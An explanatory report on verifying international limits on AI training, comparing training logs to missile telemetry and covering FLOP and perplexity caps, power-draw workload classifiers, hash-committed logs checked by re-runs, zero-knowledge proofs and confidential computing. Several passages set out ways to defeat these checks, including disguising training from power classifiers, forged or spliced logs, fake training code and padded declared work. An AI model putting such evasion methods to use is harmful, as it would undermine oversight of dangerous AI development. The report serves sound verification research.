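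Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. They settled on FLOP as a proxy because it is fairly easy to define and measure. Throw-weight was a similar proxy for the warheads a missile might carry.

A verifier can calculate total FLOP from a few records, such as the number of weights and the amount of training data, without reading most of the training log. But the draft agreement also restricts runs above 10²² FLOP to an approved list of techniques and requires the operator to submit all its code and training data. A verifier needs to read the code to check the techniques. A clause protecting access only to data relevant to compliance would therefore cover nearly the whole log, whereas much of a missile's telemetry fell outside SALT II's limits.

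Baker and colleagues consider rules that a government could express as measurable properties of models, data or code, including safety tests before wide release, public disclosure of large models, and restrictions on models specialised for military use. They don't propose a treaty. Their methods are meant for work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months, so a small violation could go undetected.

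The newest proposal comes from OpenAI, and would bind companies, not states. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want the labs to agree on those limits and to put safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested a yardstick eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Its logarithm is

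log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

where N is the number of word fragments in the test text and each p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.693 and a perplexity of 2. Better models score lower. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.7, which is close to that example if the figures are natural logarithms.

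Perplexity scores from different companies aren't directly comparable, as Davidmanheim points out, because Anthropic splits words into many more fragments than OpenAI does. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of one quarter. If the first treats the word as one fragment, its perplexity on that word is 4. If the second splits the word into two fragments and gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, although both predicted the word equally well. A verifier would need to know how each company splits text, much as analysts needed the conversion factors for a missile's telemetry.

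Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It published its own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on perplexity. Perplexity reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing code and the training strengthens whatever worked. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's objections: that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the delay to find better ways of training models.

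There is good evidence that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable. According to Lorica, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining result but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier. If that holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress. A FLOP limit has less of this problem because the draft agreement counts reinforcement learning as training.

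Companies could also game a limit on pre-training perplexity. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that a company could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would look weaker than it was. They still think the limit would be worth having alongside other measures.

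| Proposed rule | What a verifier would have to examine | What shows outside the building |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | Number of weights and amount of data, or chips used and hours run | Power use, which sets an upper bound |
| Approved techniques only (Scher and colleagues) | Training code | Nothing |
| Restrictions on military models (Baker and colleagues) | Training data, such as weapons data | Nothing |
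| Safety tests before wide release (Baker and colleagues) | The model and its test results | The release, if it is public |
| Limit on perplexity (Pachocki) | The model's predictions on an agreed text | Nothing |

### What shows outside a data centre

The draft agreement would let states use national technical means, including satellites, aircraft, intercepted signals and thermal imagery. These can reveal a large building, its power lines and the heat it gives off. The draft also lists "cyber" capabilities. If that means breaking into computers, it is the only listed method that could regularly reach the records, and the operator's security is meant to prevent it.

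A state can't hide an ICBM launch the way it could hide a data centre, which might be underground, underwater or in a building that looks like something else. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite and infrared images as a supplement to other methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking the chips instead, because few companies make them and operators can increasingly train one model across many smaller sites.

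If a monitor finds a data centre, its power use gives a rough upper bound on the computing done there. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Suppose a site has 100,000 of them, each running at 40% of its maximum and drawing 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. The site would use 150 megawatts and perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, reaching the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. It could complete more than 1,200 runs of that size in a year, but even a perfect measurement of its electricity use wouldn't show how many, if any, it had completed.

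At the other extreme, a cluster of 16 such chips would need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴, so the draft agreement can leave a cluster this small unmonitored. It would draw 24 kilowatts, too little to stand out among ordinary commercial buildings.

The volume of network traffic can also sometimes help show whether a site is training a model or answering users' questions. The weights of the 100-billion-weight model fill 200 gigabytes, and sites that train it together may have to exchange updates of about that size repeatedly, although engineers can compress them. A site that answers questions sends mostly text. At four bytes per fragment, a million fragments a second come to only four megabytes. Scher and Thiergart propose giving groups of chips enough outside bandwidth for text but too little for training updates, though inspectors would have to check the hardware.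 Traffic is less useful for monitoring from a distance, because a training run at one site needs very little outside traffic. Ten trillion fragments of training text take up about 40 terabytes, which someone could carry in on a few disks.

None of these signals identifies the model, the training data or the length of a particular run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also starts from the premise that the world can't see inside AI companies, so it publishes internal figures, including how Anthropic divides its computing power among different uses. Without such disclosures, a foreign government could still learn these things from people. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work above satellite images, and note that OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting staff at Microsoft.

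### Telling training from use

Monitors might be able to tell whether a data centre is training models or running finished ones, because the two use power differently. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training keeps thousands of chips at or near full power for days or months, so its hourly power use resembles a steady industrial load. But many of the chips can fall idle together within seconds, and the site's power then drops to 20–25% of its maximum before recovering just as fast. Power use fluctuates more randomly when a company runs finished models.

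It is still uncertain whether a monitor could detect AI training from a power meter outside the building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies the problem, including the case of an operator who tries to hide the training, but it uses simulated power data because real measurements were lacking. Some other workloads also resemble training. Operators also have an innocent reason to smooth out the power swings, which strain the grid. A smooth power curve would then be as ambiguous as an encrypted telemetry channel, which might have hidden a violation or only a troublesome warhead.

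The best results come from measurements taken much closer to the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of computing job. Their classifier separated training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models absent from its training data.

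Measuring a chip's current can distinguish training from running a finished model, because only training repeatedly updates the weights. During each update, the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory, which causes a recognisable dip in the current.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training. They tested each disguise on a classifier trained on the other three but not on that one. The classifier caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises. For the fourth, it caught 48% to 88%, depending on the model, and at least 98% after they added another rule. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

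This is more encouraging than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they judged that classifying workloads by power use would probably be difficult against a determined state. But the experiment covered one chip and fairly small models, of 4 to 21 billion weights. The probe also has to be on the chip's own cable, so an inspector could use this method but a listening post abroad could not. An earlier study by Rahman and Tajdari got good results from chips' built-in power sensors, which need no probe. But the operator's software reports those readings and could forge them or replay old ones. START I had a similar weakness because the testing state calculated the acceleration profile itself.

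Even a perfect classifier would not be enough to verify compliance, because the draft agreement permits small training runs, and an hour of forbidden training may look just like an hour of permitted training. Baker and colleagues conclude that classification alone is too coarse to verify rules against particular kinds of training or use.

### Encryption as the normal state

The Soviet Union had mostly transmitted its telemetry unencrypted, so the United States could see when encryption began, object to a particular test, and later ask for a return to the practice of June 1979.

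Unlike missile testing, computing has no unencrypted past to return to. Banks encrypt payments, hospitals encrypt patient records, web browsers encrypt nearly all the pages they fetch, and AI companies encrypt their models and logs. Encrypted traffic from a data centre is therefore not evidence that anyone is hiding a violation. In 1990, American intelligence officials favoured a rule preserving "current practices" for telemetry, but the same rule for AI workloads would preserve encryption.

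This would also weaken any rule that depended on intent. Soviet engineers may have had an innocent reason to encrypt, but AI companies almost always have one. If a treaty banned only encryption meant to obstruct verification, nearly every operator could truthfully cite an innocent reason, even an operator that was breaking the treaty's limits.

The United States lost nothing when a Soviet missile broadcast unencrypted telemetry, but a government that persuaded its rival to stop encrypting model weights might see the model spread to third countries or criminal groups. Scher and Thiergart list protecting weights among the work that must start early, and one of their methods for monitoring how people use a model depends on keeping its weights inside a known data centre. Copying START I's near-total ban on encryption for AI would therefore damage verification. It could also expose the data of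 banks and hospitals that rent computers in the same buildings.

### Owners, events and the pace of change

The Soviet government owned its missiles and their data, so it could agree to disclose them. An AI company owns its model, but it may rent chips from another company, and it holds text that belongs to its users. A government that signed an agreement would need the legal power to make all these parties comply. Companies can also volunteer access. Anthropic, for example, plans to let outside evaluators work on its premises with access comparable to what its own risk assessors have.

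AI developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy that did not apply to missile tests. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures, one number per model, gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Full training logs would reveal far more. START I barred each government from publishing the other's tapes, but an American agency that received a Chinese company's logs would be in the same country as that company's main competitors. Baker and colleagues, citing an earlier paper by Baker on nuclear verification, stress that states have historically found it hard to accept methods that leak security or trade secrets.

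The number of AI training runs to monitor depends on the compute threshold. American analysts had data from more than twenty SS-25 flights by the end of 1985, after less than three years of testing. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement gives an estimate of about 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4 in 2023. Inspectors could examine that many one at a time. However, the draft agreement's monitoring would start at a thousandth of that size, where there are far more runs. A count of finished models also leaves out experiments and failed runs.

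A missile test is also easier to detect than a training run. The launch is visible, the flight is over within an hour, and under START I the other side received advance notice. An operator can pause a training run, resume it weeks later or move it to another building, with no outside sign of when it begins or ends. Under an AI agreement, a verifier would depend on the operator to declare each run and would need a separate way to find undeclared runs.

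Missile measurements changed slowly, and SALT II allowed the weights of a new missile to vary by only 5% after its twenty-fifth launch. By an estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the FLOP needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and companies could then train a model with that capability without monitoring. The draft agreement therefore also restricts research into better training methods and lets its technical body lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days.

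Perplexity has lately changed even faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a paper from the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. The recent trend is uncertain because it rests on a few months of data, and outsiders could not repeat the measurement without the text OpenAI used, which came from its own codebase. At the earlier rate, a company would have taken eleven months to go from 0.7 to 0.68, the range in which Pachocki expects new capabilities. At the recent rate it would take about 47 days, which is less than the 65 days that START I, as amended, allowed for delivering the tapes.

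## Encrypted training logs

A training log is the closest thing in AI to missile telemetry. Engineers collect both to find out whether an expensive flight or training run is working, and both record quantities that an agreement might limit. But a full training log, unlike telemetry, contains what someone would need to repeat the run. A verifier can therefore check part of a log by redoing that part of the training.

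### What a log can show

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set thresholds on total computation, with outright bans starting anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme for checking compliance with rules on large training runs. It also lists other properties that a log could reveal, including the share of training done by reinforcement learning, whether the data contains code for cyberattacks, and how the model performs on agreed tests.

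| Item in the log | What it helps to establish | Limit it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware use: which chips ran, and for how long | How much computing the run could have used | Cap on total FLOP |
| Settings: number of weights, amount of data, type of training | How much computing the run should have needed | Cap on total FLOP, approved techniques |
| Code | How the developer trained the model | Approved techniques |
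| Data and its order | What the model learned from | Bans on certain content |
| Saved intermediate models | Whether the declared run took place | All of these, and limits on capability |
| Error curve | Whether progress was plausible for a run of that size | None directly, but it can expose a false record |

A verifier can check the entries against one another, as analysts did with telemetry channels. Training the model in the earlier example, with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments, takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, one chip would need about 4.2 million hours, and 10,000 chips would need 17 days. If the hardware records show 8 million chip-hours, the developer either used the chips inefficiently or also used them for something else. A verifier also wouldn't have to guess what each entry means, because the code and settings provide the equivalent of START I's "interpretive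 data".

### Checking a log that stays encrypted

A hash commitment lets a developer keep a log secret but prevents the developer from changing it later without detection. The developer runs the log through a public formula that produces a fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long, and gives the fingerprint to the verifier. Changing a single character in the log produces a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the log from its fingerprint, or to find a second file with the same fingerprint. If an entry is short, such as a number of chip-hours, a verifier could discover it by hashing every plausible value until one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the entry before hashing it.

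The developer has to hash the readable log, because a hash of the encrypted version may not prove what the log contained. For example, a developer who hashed only a log encrypted with a one-time pad could later invent a key that decrypts it to an innocent log.

Developers can also combine many fingerprints into one by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. With such a hash tree covering 10,000 saved models, a developer can show that any one model is in the tree by supplying 14 other hashes. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed a hash tree for training records, so that a developer would need to disclose only the small part under examination.

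Shavit adapted this kind of record to arms control. The scheme also drew on proof-of-learning, a 2021 method by which a developer could prove that it had trained a particular model. With some later refinements, it would work as follows:

1. Before training, the developer gives the verifier hashes of the code, the settings, the data in the order of use, and the random seed, a number from which the computer generates the model's starting weights.
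2. During training, the developer saves the model at regular intervals, encrypts each copy with its own key and immediately hands over a hash of the unencrypted copy. The saved models divide the run into segments.
3. Once the verifier has the hashes, it picks some segments at random.
4. The developer decrypts those segments inside a computing cluster that both sides trust. The cluster checks them against the hashes, loads the model saved at the start of each segment and repeats the training up to the next saved model.
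5. The cluster compares its result with the developer's and reports only whether the segment passed.

The cluster can then test the same material against the agreement's limits. In Shavit's design, the cluster has no outside connection and no permanent storage, so the verifier never sees the data or the weights. Protected hardware might eventually run these tests on the developer's own chips.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, Cankaya doubts that rival states could ever agree to trust the same advanced chip. Cankaya proposes putting at least three separate computers inside the developer's facility, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and releasing a result only if they all agree. Each side's computer would also withhold the developer's claimed result from the faster machine that repeats the calculation, so that machine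 could not copy the expected answer if someone had tampered with it.

The developer must hand over the hashes before anyone chooses the segments, or it could prepare those segments honestly and falsify the rest. Under the method in *SciCheck* (2026), the choice depends on a random number that doesn't exist until after the handover, such as one derived from the next entry in a public ledger.

Selecting segments at random also lets a verifier avoid revealing its suspicions or sources. The risk of such disclosure kept American officials from telling the Soviets which telemetry channels they needed. The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as Shavit points out, so a developer falsifying a log has to commit to it without knowing every test the log must pass.

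### Why an honest re-run can give a different answer

Repeating a segment rarely reproduces the saved model exactly, because chips round their results and the order of additions then matters. For example, a chip that keeps about seven significant digits gets 0 if it adds 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000, but gets 1 if it does the subtraction first. Thousands of chips working together may add their partial results in a different order each time, and the small differences grow as training continues.

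Shavit's test therefore accepts a re-run that comes close enough to the saved model. It treats each model as a long list of weights and requires that

‖W − W′‖ < ε

where W is the developer's saved model, W′ is the result of the re-run, and the bars stand for the distance between the two lists. The tolerance, ε, has to be large enough for an honest developer to pass, but a larger tolerance gives a dishonest one more room. *SciCheck* divides the distance by how far the weights moved during the segment. If training moved them by 50 units and the re-run misses by 0.5, the error is 1%, while a miss of 40 units would be an error of 80%.

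Using a different type of chip for the re-run makes the comparison harder. *OVIG* (2026) addresses this by comparing gradients (the adjustments that training would make next) at the saved model and at the re-run's result.

Developers could instead make their training exactly repeatable. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), put the resulting slowdown at 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 chips. The slowdown could be much greater for large models whose layers must each be split across several chips. Existing settings that make communication between those chips repeatable reduce the available bandwidth by 64% to 89%, and the proposed remedy has not yet been built.

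Even when a training run can be repeated exactly, a mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software. Cankaya would investigate a re-run that gives the wrong result, but treat a missing record, or one that doesn't match its hash, as an outright failure. The distinction is sensible because rounding can produce a slightly different model but cannot alter a stored file.

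### How many segments to check

Suppose a developer has falsified a fraction f of the segments, and that re-running a false segment always exposes it. Each segment drawn at random is genuine with probability 1 − f. The probability that n draws find at least one false segment is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the segments are false, a random check of 300 has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%, and the verifier needs about 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

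| Share of segments that are false | Chance of detection with 300 checks | Chance of detection with 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% |

The size of the run hardly affects these probabilities, but it does affect how much computation the checks require. If the 17-day run is divided into 10,000 segments, re-running 300 of them repeats 3% of the training, which would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips about five days. Re-running 3,000 would take 52 days. Shorter segments would reduce the computation needed for each check, but the developer would have to save more models. At 200 gigabytes each, 10,000 saved models fill two million gigabytes, not counting the other data needed to resume training from them.

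The share of false segments is also a poor measure of a violation's seriousness. A developer could splice a model from an undeclared run into the log of a declared one, and the false segment at the splice might conceal more computing than all the others used. Every segment before and after it would be genuine, so only one in 10,000 would be false, and 300 checks would have a 3% chance of finding it.

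Baker and colleagues recommend a low-compute test of every segment alongside the re-runs, such as checking for abrupt jumps in the weights between consecutive saved models. Shavit suggests that a developer could prove the distance between two saved models cryptographically, without revealing either. A developer might also declare one long run as several short ones, each beginning where the last ended. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that the verifier can regenerate from the seed.

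Random sampling would also almost certainly miss small amounts of banned data, such as a few hundred documents among 10 trillion fragments. But scanning data takes much less compute than training on it. Running a model takes roughly two FLOP per weight for each fragment, so a classifier with 100 million weights could scan the whole dataset with about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, one three-thousandth of the compute used in the training run. To check compliance with a ban on content, the verifier should use the trusted cluster to scan everything, provided that a classifier can recognise the banned content.

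### False logs that might pass

The calculation above assumes that a re-run always exposes a false segment, but this is not yet established. By 2022, other researchers had published ways to fool the original proof-of-learning method. Shavit's problem is harder because a state might put more resources into constructing a false log than it put into the training itself, and it would have the true log to work from. Shavit left open how to make the resources needed for such a forgery impractically large.

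Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added a test based on memorization. A model briefly does unusually well on data it has just seen, so each saved model should do unusually well on the data logged immediately before it. Their methods, combined with a random seed that the developer commits to in advance, caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature. But a developer could train on undeclared data in addition to all the declared data. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that the memorization test could not reliably detect this.

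The training code can also be fake. Baker and colleagues describe a program that is passed off as training a model but copies finished weights hidden in the training data. A re-run would reproduce the result perfectly, because the program would copy the same weights again. The verifier would have to check that the code has the structure of real training, with separate steps for measuring the error, calculating the gradients and adjusting the weights.

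Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty. The model generates much of its own training data by attempting tasks, so the developer can't commit to that data before the run. The developer could commit to each batch as the model produces it, but the verifier would then also have to check how the developer produced the batch. This problem matters more than it did in 2023 because companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve their models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists proofs of training as needing research and development.

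### What newer methods cost

Liu and Sharma reduced the work of checking by doing some of it during training. Their software writes a signed record of every update to the weights, linked to the record before it, and immediately repeats a random 1% of the updates. For a model with 2 billion weights, this made training take up to 19% longer and use up to 11% more memory. In their tests, the software detected nearly all data insertions, removals and substitutions that were large enough to matter. By the sampling formula, repeating 1% of updates would catch a developer who falsified 300 updates about 95% of the time, but one who falsified a single update only 1% of the time. Each record also contains a compact fingerprint of the weights, which provides a further check.

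Liu and Sharma's method is the most practical of the recent ones, but they designed it to make published research more trustworthy. They assume that the developer cannot alter or imitate a disguised program running on the developer's own machine. A government checking a rival state should not accept that assumption, though a conference might.

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid both the disguised program and the trusted cluster. It is a cryptographic proof that someone carried out a calculation correctly, and it doesn't reveal the private data involved. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes such proofs for the further training of an existing model. They disclose only hashes, totals and whether the developer followed the agreed data policy.

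Such proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of further training takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving every step of a 17-day run on the same chips would take more than 46 years.

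Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would prove only randomly chosen parts of a run. The developer would commit to intermediate results as the chips produced them, and a device on the network would independently hash the traffic between machines. Each proof could also carry forward a running total of the computing used:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + the FLOP used in step t

The proof would fail if F(t) exceeded the agreed cap, so the verifier could enforce the cap while training was still under way. For a model with 405 billion weights, the developer's costs would rise by an estimated 2% to 10%. Most of this increase comes from making the training repeatable, and hashing adds 0.5% to 1.5%.

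The paper describes a system that does not exist yet. It estimates that a deployable proof of concept will take about three years, and it lists 13 unsolved problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their weights for each token. Re-running training segments in a trusted cluster is therefore the better basis for a near-term agreement, even though the two sides would have to build and guard the cluster together.

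### Encrypting, refusing, deleting and never recording

SALT II named only encryption, but a clause on training logs would have to distinguish four acts.

Encrypting a log after committing to it does not weaken verification, because the hashes already fix the log's contents and the developer can still reveal any part the verifier selects. Banning such encryption would not help the verifier and would make the model easier to steal.

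*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would hold training data, notes that someone has to decrypt the saved weights before the check can run. The developer can keep the key as long as it uses it inside the trusted cluster to decrypt the segment the verifier has selected. But Shavit would treat a refusal to decrypt as a sign of guilt, and compares it to a company's refusal to cooperate with a financial audit. A developer might honestly doubt that the cluster was secure, but it should raise that objection before training begins. If a developer could avoid the check by objecting after the selection or saying it had lost the key, any violator could do the same.

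Deleting a log leaves the verifier with hashes that show the records once existed. Developers have an ordinary reason to delete saved models, which take up a lot of storage, so the timing matters. *SciCheck* has the developer commit to its saved models after each pass through the training data. The verifier then draws segments to check, and the developer keeps those and deletes the rest. Since developers may train large language models on most of their data only once, an agreement might use a day's training as the interval instead. It would then be a violation to delete any segment before the draw, but routine to delete the unselected ones afterwards. The verifier could not return to the deleted segments years later with better tests, though, and Cankaya values the possibility of such later checks as a deterrent.

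If a developer never records the data, there is no hash and nothing to decrypt, and the developer can truthfully say that it neither concealed nor destroyed anything. A missile without a fuel-flow sensor raised the same problem under START I. Developers already save some copies of the model during training to recover from crashes, but they may not keep the exact order of the data or the random numbers, which are needed to repeat a segment of training reliably. An agreement would therefore have to list the records that a developer must create and say when each hash is due. The verifier would notice a missing hash on the day it was due, and would not have to prove that the missing record would have shown a violation.

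### Runs that nobody declared

Hash commitments cannot reveal a training run that the developer never declared, because the verifier has no hashes from that run and draws its random samples only from declared segments.

Scher and Thiergart propose one remedy, which is for each data centre to keep a register of what its chips have done. The verifier would check the entries, partly by re-running some of the work, and then assess whether enough chip-hours remained unexplained for a forbidden run. A dishonest operator could exaggerate its declared work. In an example from Baker and colleagues, the operator declares code that includes unnecessary calculations, never runs those calculations, and uses them to explain the missing hours.

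Power readings can limit this kind of cheating only if the verifier also re-runs declared work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied this with Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden computing equal to 116% of the machines' declared capacity. With re-runs and the tightest restrictions in the study, the figure fell to 5.9%. At a site with 100,000 H100s, that is equivalent to 5,900 chips, enough to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about five days.

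Shavit proposes having the chips record evidence. At random moments, built-in software would save a hash of the weights in a chip's memory, and the developer would have to produce a training log that accounted for the hash. Inspectors would examine a random selection of chips. For a developer with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculated that 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of detecting a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. The scheme would require chips whose owners could not disable the recording software without being detected.

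Other researchers are looking for ways to show that a data centre did no such training. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes testing for a property that ordinary use of finished models has and large-scale training lacks, without requiring the developer to reveal confidential information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) would hash all the traffic entering and leaving a cluster, so that the operator would later have to account for it. Both methods work only if the verifier knows where the data centre is. Shavit proposes finding chips in secret data centres by tracking them from the factory and keeping a register of their owners.

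## Confidential computing

Hash commitments tie a developer to the contents of its training log, but the log still comes from the developer's own machines. Confidential computing offers another source of evidence, because a chip can sign a statement about the code it loaded. Chip makers developed the technology to let customers rent computers without the owner seeing their data, so it can hinder a verifier as well as help one. The effect depends on what software runs inside the protected area and who can vouch for the chip.

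### How a chip protects a workload and reports on it

The operator of an ordinary data centre can read whatever its machines are processing. When a customer runs a model there, the questions, answers and model weights sit unencrypted in the host computer's memory (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*).

Confidential computing blocks that access with a protected area in the hardware, which has to span both the AI server's ordinary processors (CPUs) and its AI chips. The CPU encrypts the memory that holds the customer's workload, using keys that the operator's software never receives. The AI chip protects its main memory with access controls but does not encrypt it, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026). The hardware also encrypts data travelling between the CPU and the AI chips and, on recent models, between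 AI chips.

The customer then needs to know that the protected area is genuine and contains the right software. As the software loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a measurement, which works like the fingerprint of a training log. The chip signs the measurement with a private key, and the signed statement is the attestation. Producing the signature requires the private key, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Nvidia puts a different private key into each chip during manufacture and never exposes it to software, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

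A checking service compares the measurement, a hash of the software, with a list of known-good values. Nvidia runs such a service, which combines evidence from its own chip and an Intel or AMD CPU. The customer's model stays encrypted until the check succeeds. According to Nvidia, if the measurements match, a separate server sends the decryption key into the protected memory. If someone has altered the software, the hash is different and the server does not send the key. The check normally happens once, when the workload starts.

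### Products, adoption and slowdown

Nvidia introduced confidential computing with its Hopper chips, which include the H100. It later extended the feature to groups of up to eight Blackwell chips linked by encrypted connections. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends it to a whole rack of 72 AI chips and 36 CPUs. According to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, Google has added a system for "secure and confidential inference", meaning running finished models, to its own AI chips. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the other chip designers that have built or announced versions.

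*NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names eleven cloud providers that are adopting Nvidia's version of confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud and CoreWeave. The list is better evidence of availability than of use, because a provider can offer the feature even if few customers turn it on.

Measurements of the slowdown vary widely, mostly because of software.

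| Workload | Hardware | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Running a large model, well configured (Asad and Grunseid) | 4 or 8 Nvidia B200s | 1.5% to 3% |
| Running a small model on unmodified software (Asad and Grunseid) | 1 B200 | 34% to 39% |
| Running models on default settings (Yin and Wang) | 1 Nvidia B300 | 13% to 27% |
| Running a large model with updated software (Nvidia) | B300s | 1% to 7.5% |
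| Training models of 41 and 43 billion weights (Asad and Grunseid) | 8 B200s | 11% to 13% longer per step, or 24% with lower-precision arithmetic |

Protection hardly slows the arithmetic. Yin and Wang found that a protected B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. The slowdown comes from moving data in and out of the protected area, and software that moves it in many small pieces slows the most. One large model took 287 seconds to load with the standard software and 8.4 seconds after Yin and Wang rewrote the loading program.

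Training slows down more because the chips constantly exchange updates, and encrypting them takes time. With a 13% slowdown, the 17-day training run in the earlier example would take about 19 days. But Asad and Grunseid tested one server with eight chips, while a large run uses thousands. On their system, confidential mode also blocked the fast direct connection between chips in different servers, so the data had to go through the CPUs. They did not measure how much this would slow training. Developers can already run finished models confidentially with little slowdown, but the effect on the largest training runs, which an agreement is most likely to limit, is much less certain.

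### When the operator cannot answer the inspector

Suppose an agreement requires cloud companies to report large training runs, and a customer uses confidential computing. The cloud company can tell an inspector how many chips the customer rented, for how long, and how much power they used. It can't say what the customer ran on them, even if it wants to cooperate. The Soviet government had readable telemetry and chose not to share it, whereas a cloud company may have nothing readable to hand over.

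The operator's usual diagnostic tools don't help either, because confidential mode disables Nvidia's tools for tracing a chip's calculations, along with some precise timers, which could leak protected data. A tap on the links between chips would collect only encrypted traffic. Physical signals such as power draw remain, though. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, the protected chips drew nearly as much power as unprotected ones when working at the same rate, but about a fifth less when unmodified software kept them waiting for data. An inspector with a probe on the power cable might still be able to tell training from other work, although the extra waiting would change the pattern that a classifier has to recognise.

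An agreement could avoid most of this difficulty by requiring the developer, as well as the operator, to report. The developer chooses the software that runs in the protected area, so it can choose software that produces evidence for the inspector.

### What attestation can tell an inspector

A measurement is useful to an inspector only if the inspector knows which program it corresponds to. Even then, a match may reveal little. If the measured software is a standard operating system with a standard training library, a match shows only that the machine could train almost any model, because the size of the model and the amount of data are specified later as settings.

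The inspector therefore needs software designed for verification. For example, both sides could read and approve a small monitoring program, which would load first and then start the developer's private training code. The monitoring program would hash the code and data, count the operations and sign the totals. The inspector would receive the attestation for the monitoring program and the signed totals, but never the code, data or weights.

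Baker and colleagues propose a similar tool called workload certificates. A certificate could record that a particular model came from particular code and data, and a limited open-source version already exists. To prevent a developer from omitting an inconvenient certificate, they would make the chip permanently reject any system software that the parties had not approved. One unsolved problem is how the software would recognise disguised model weights and training data.

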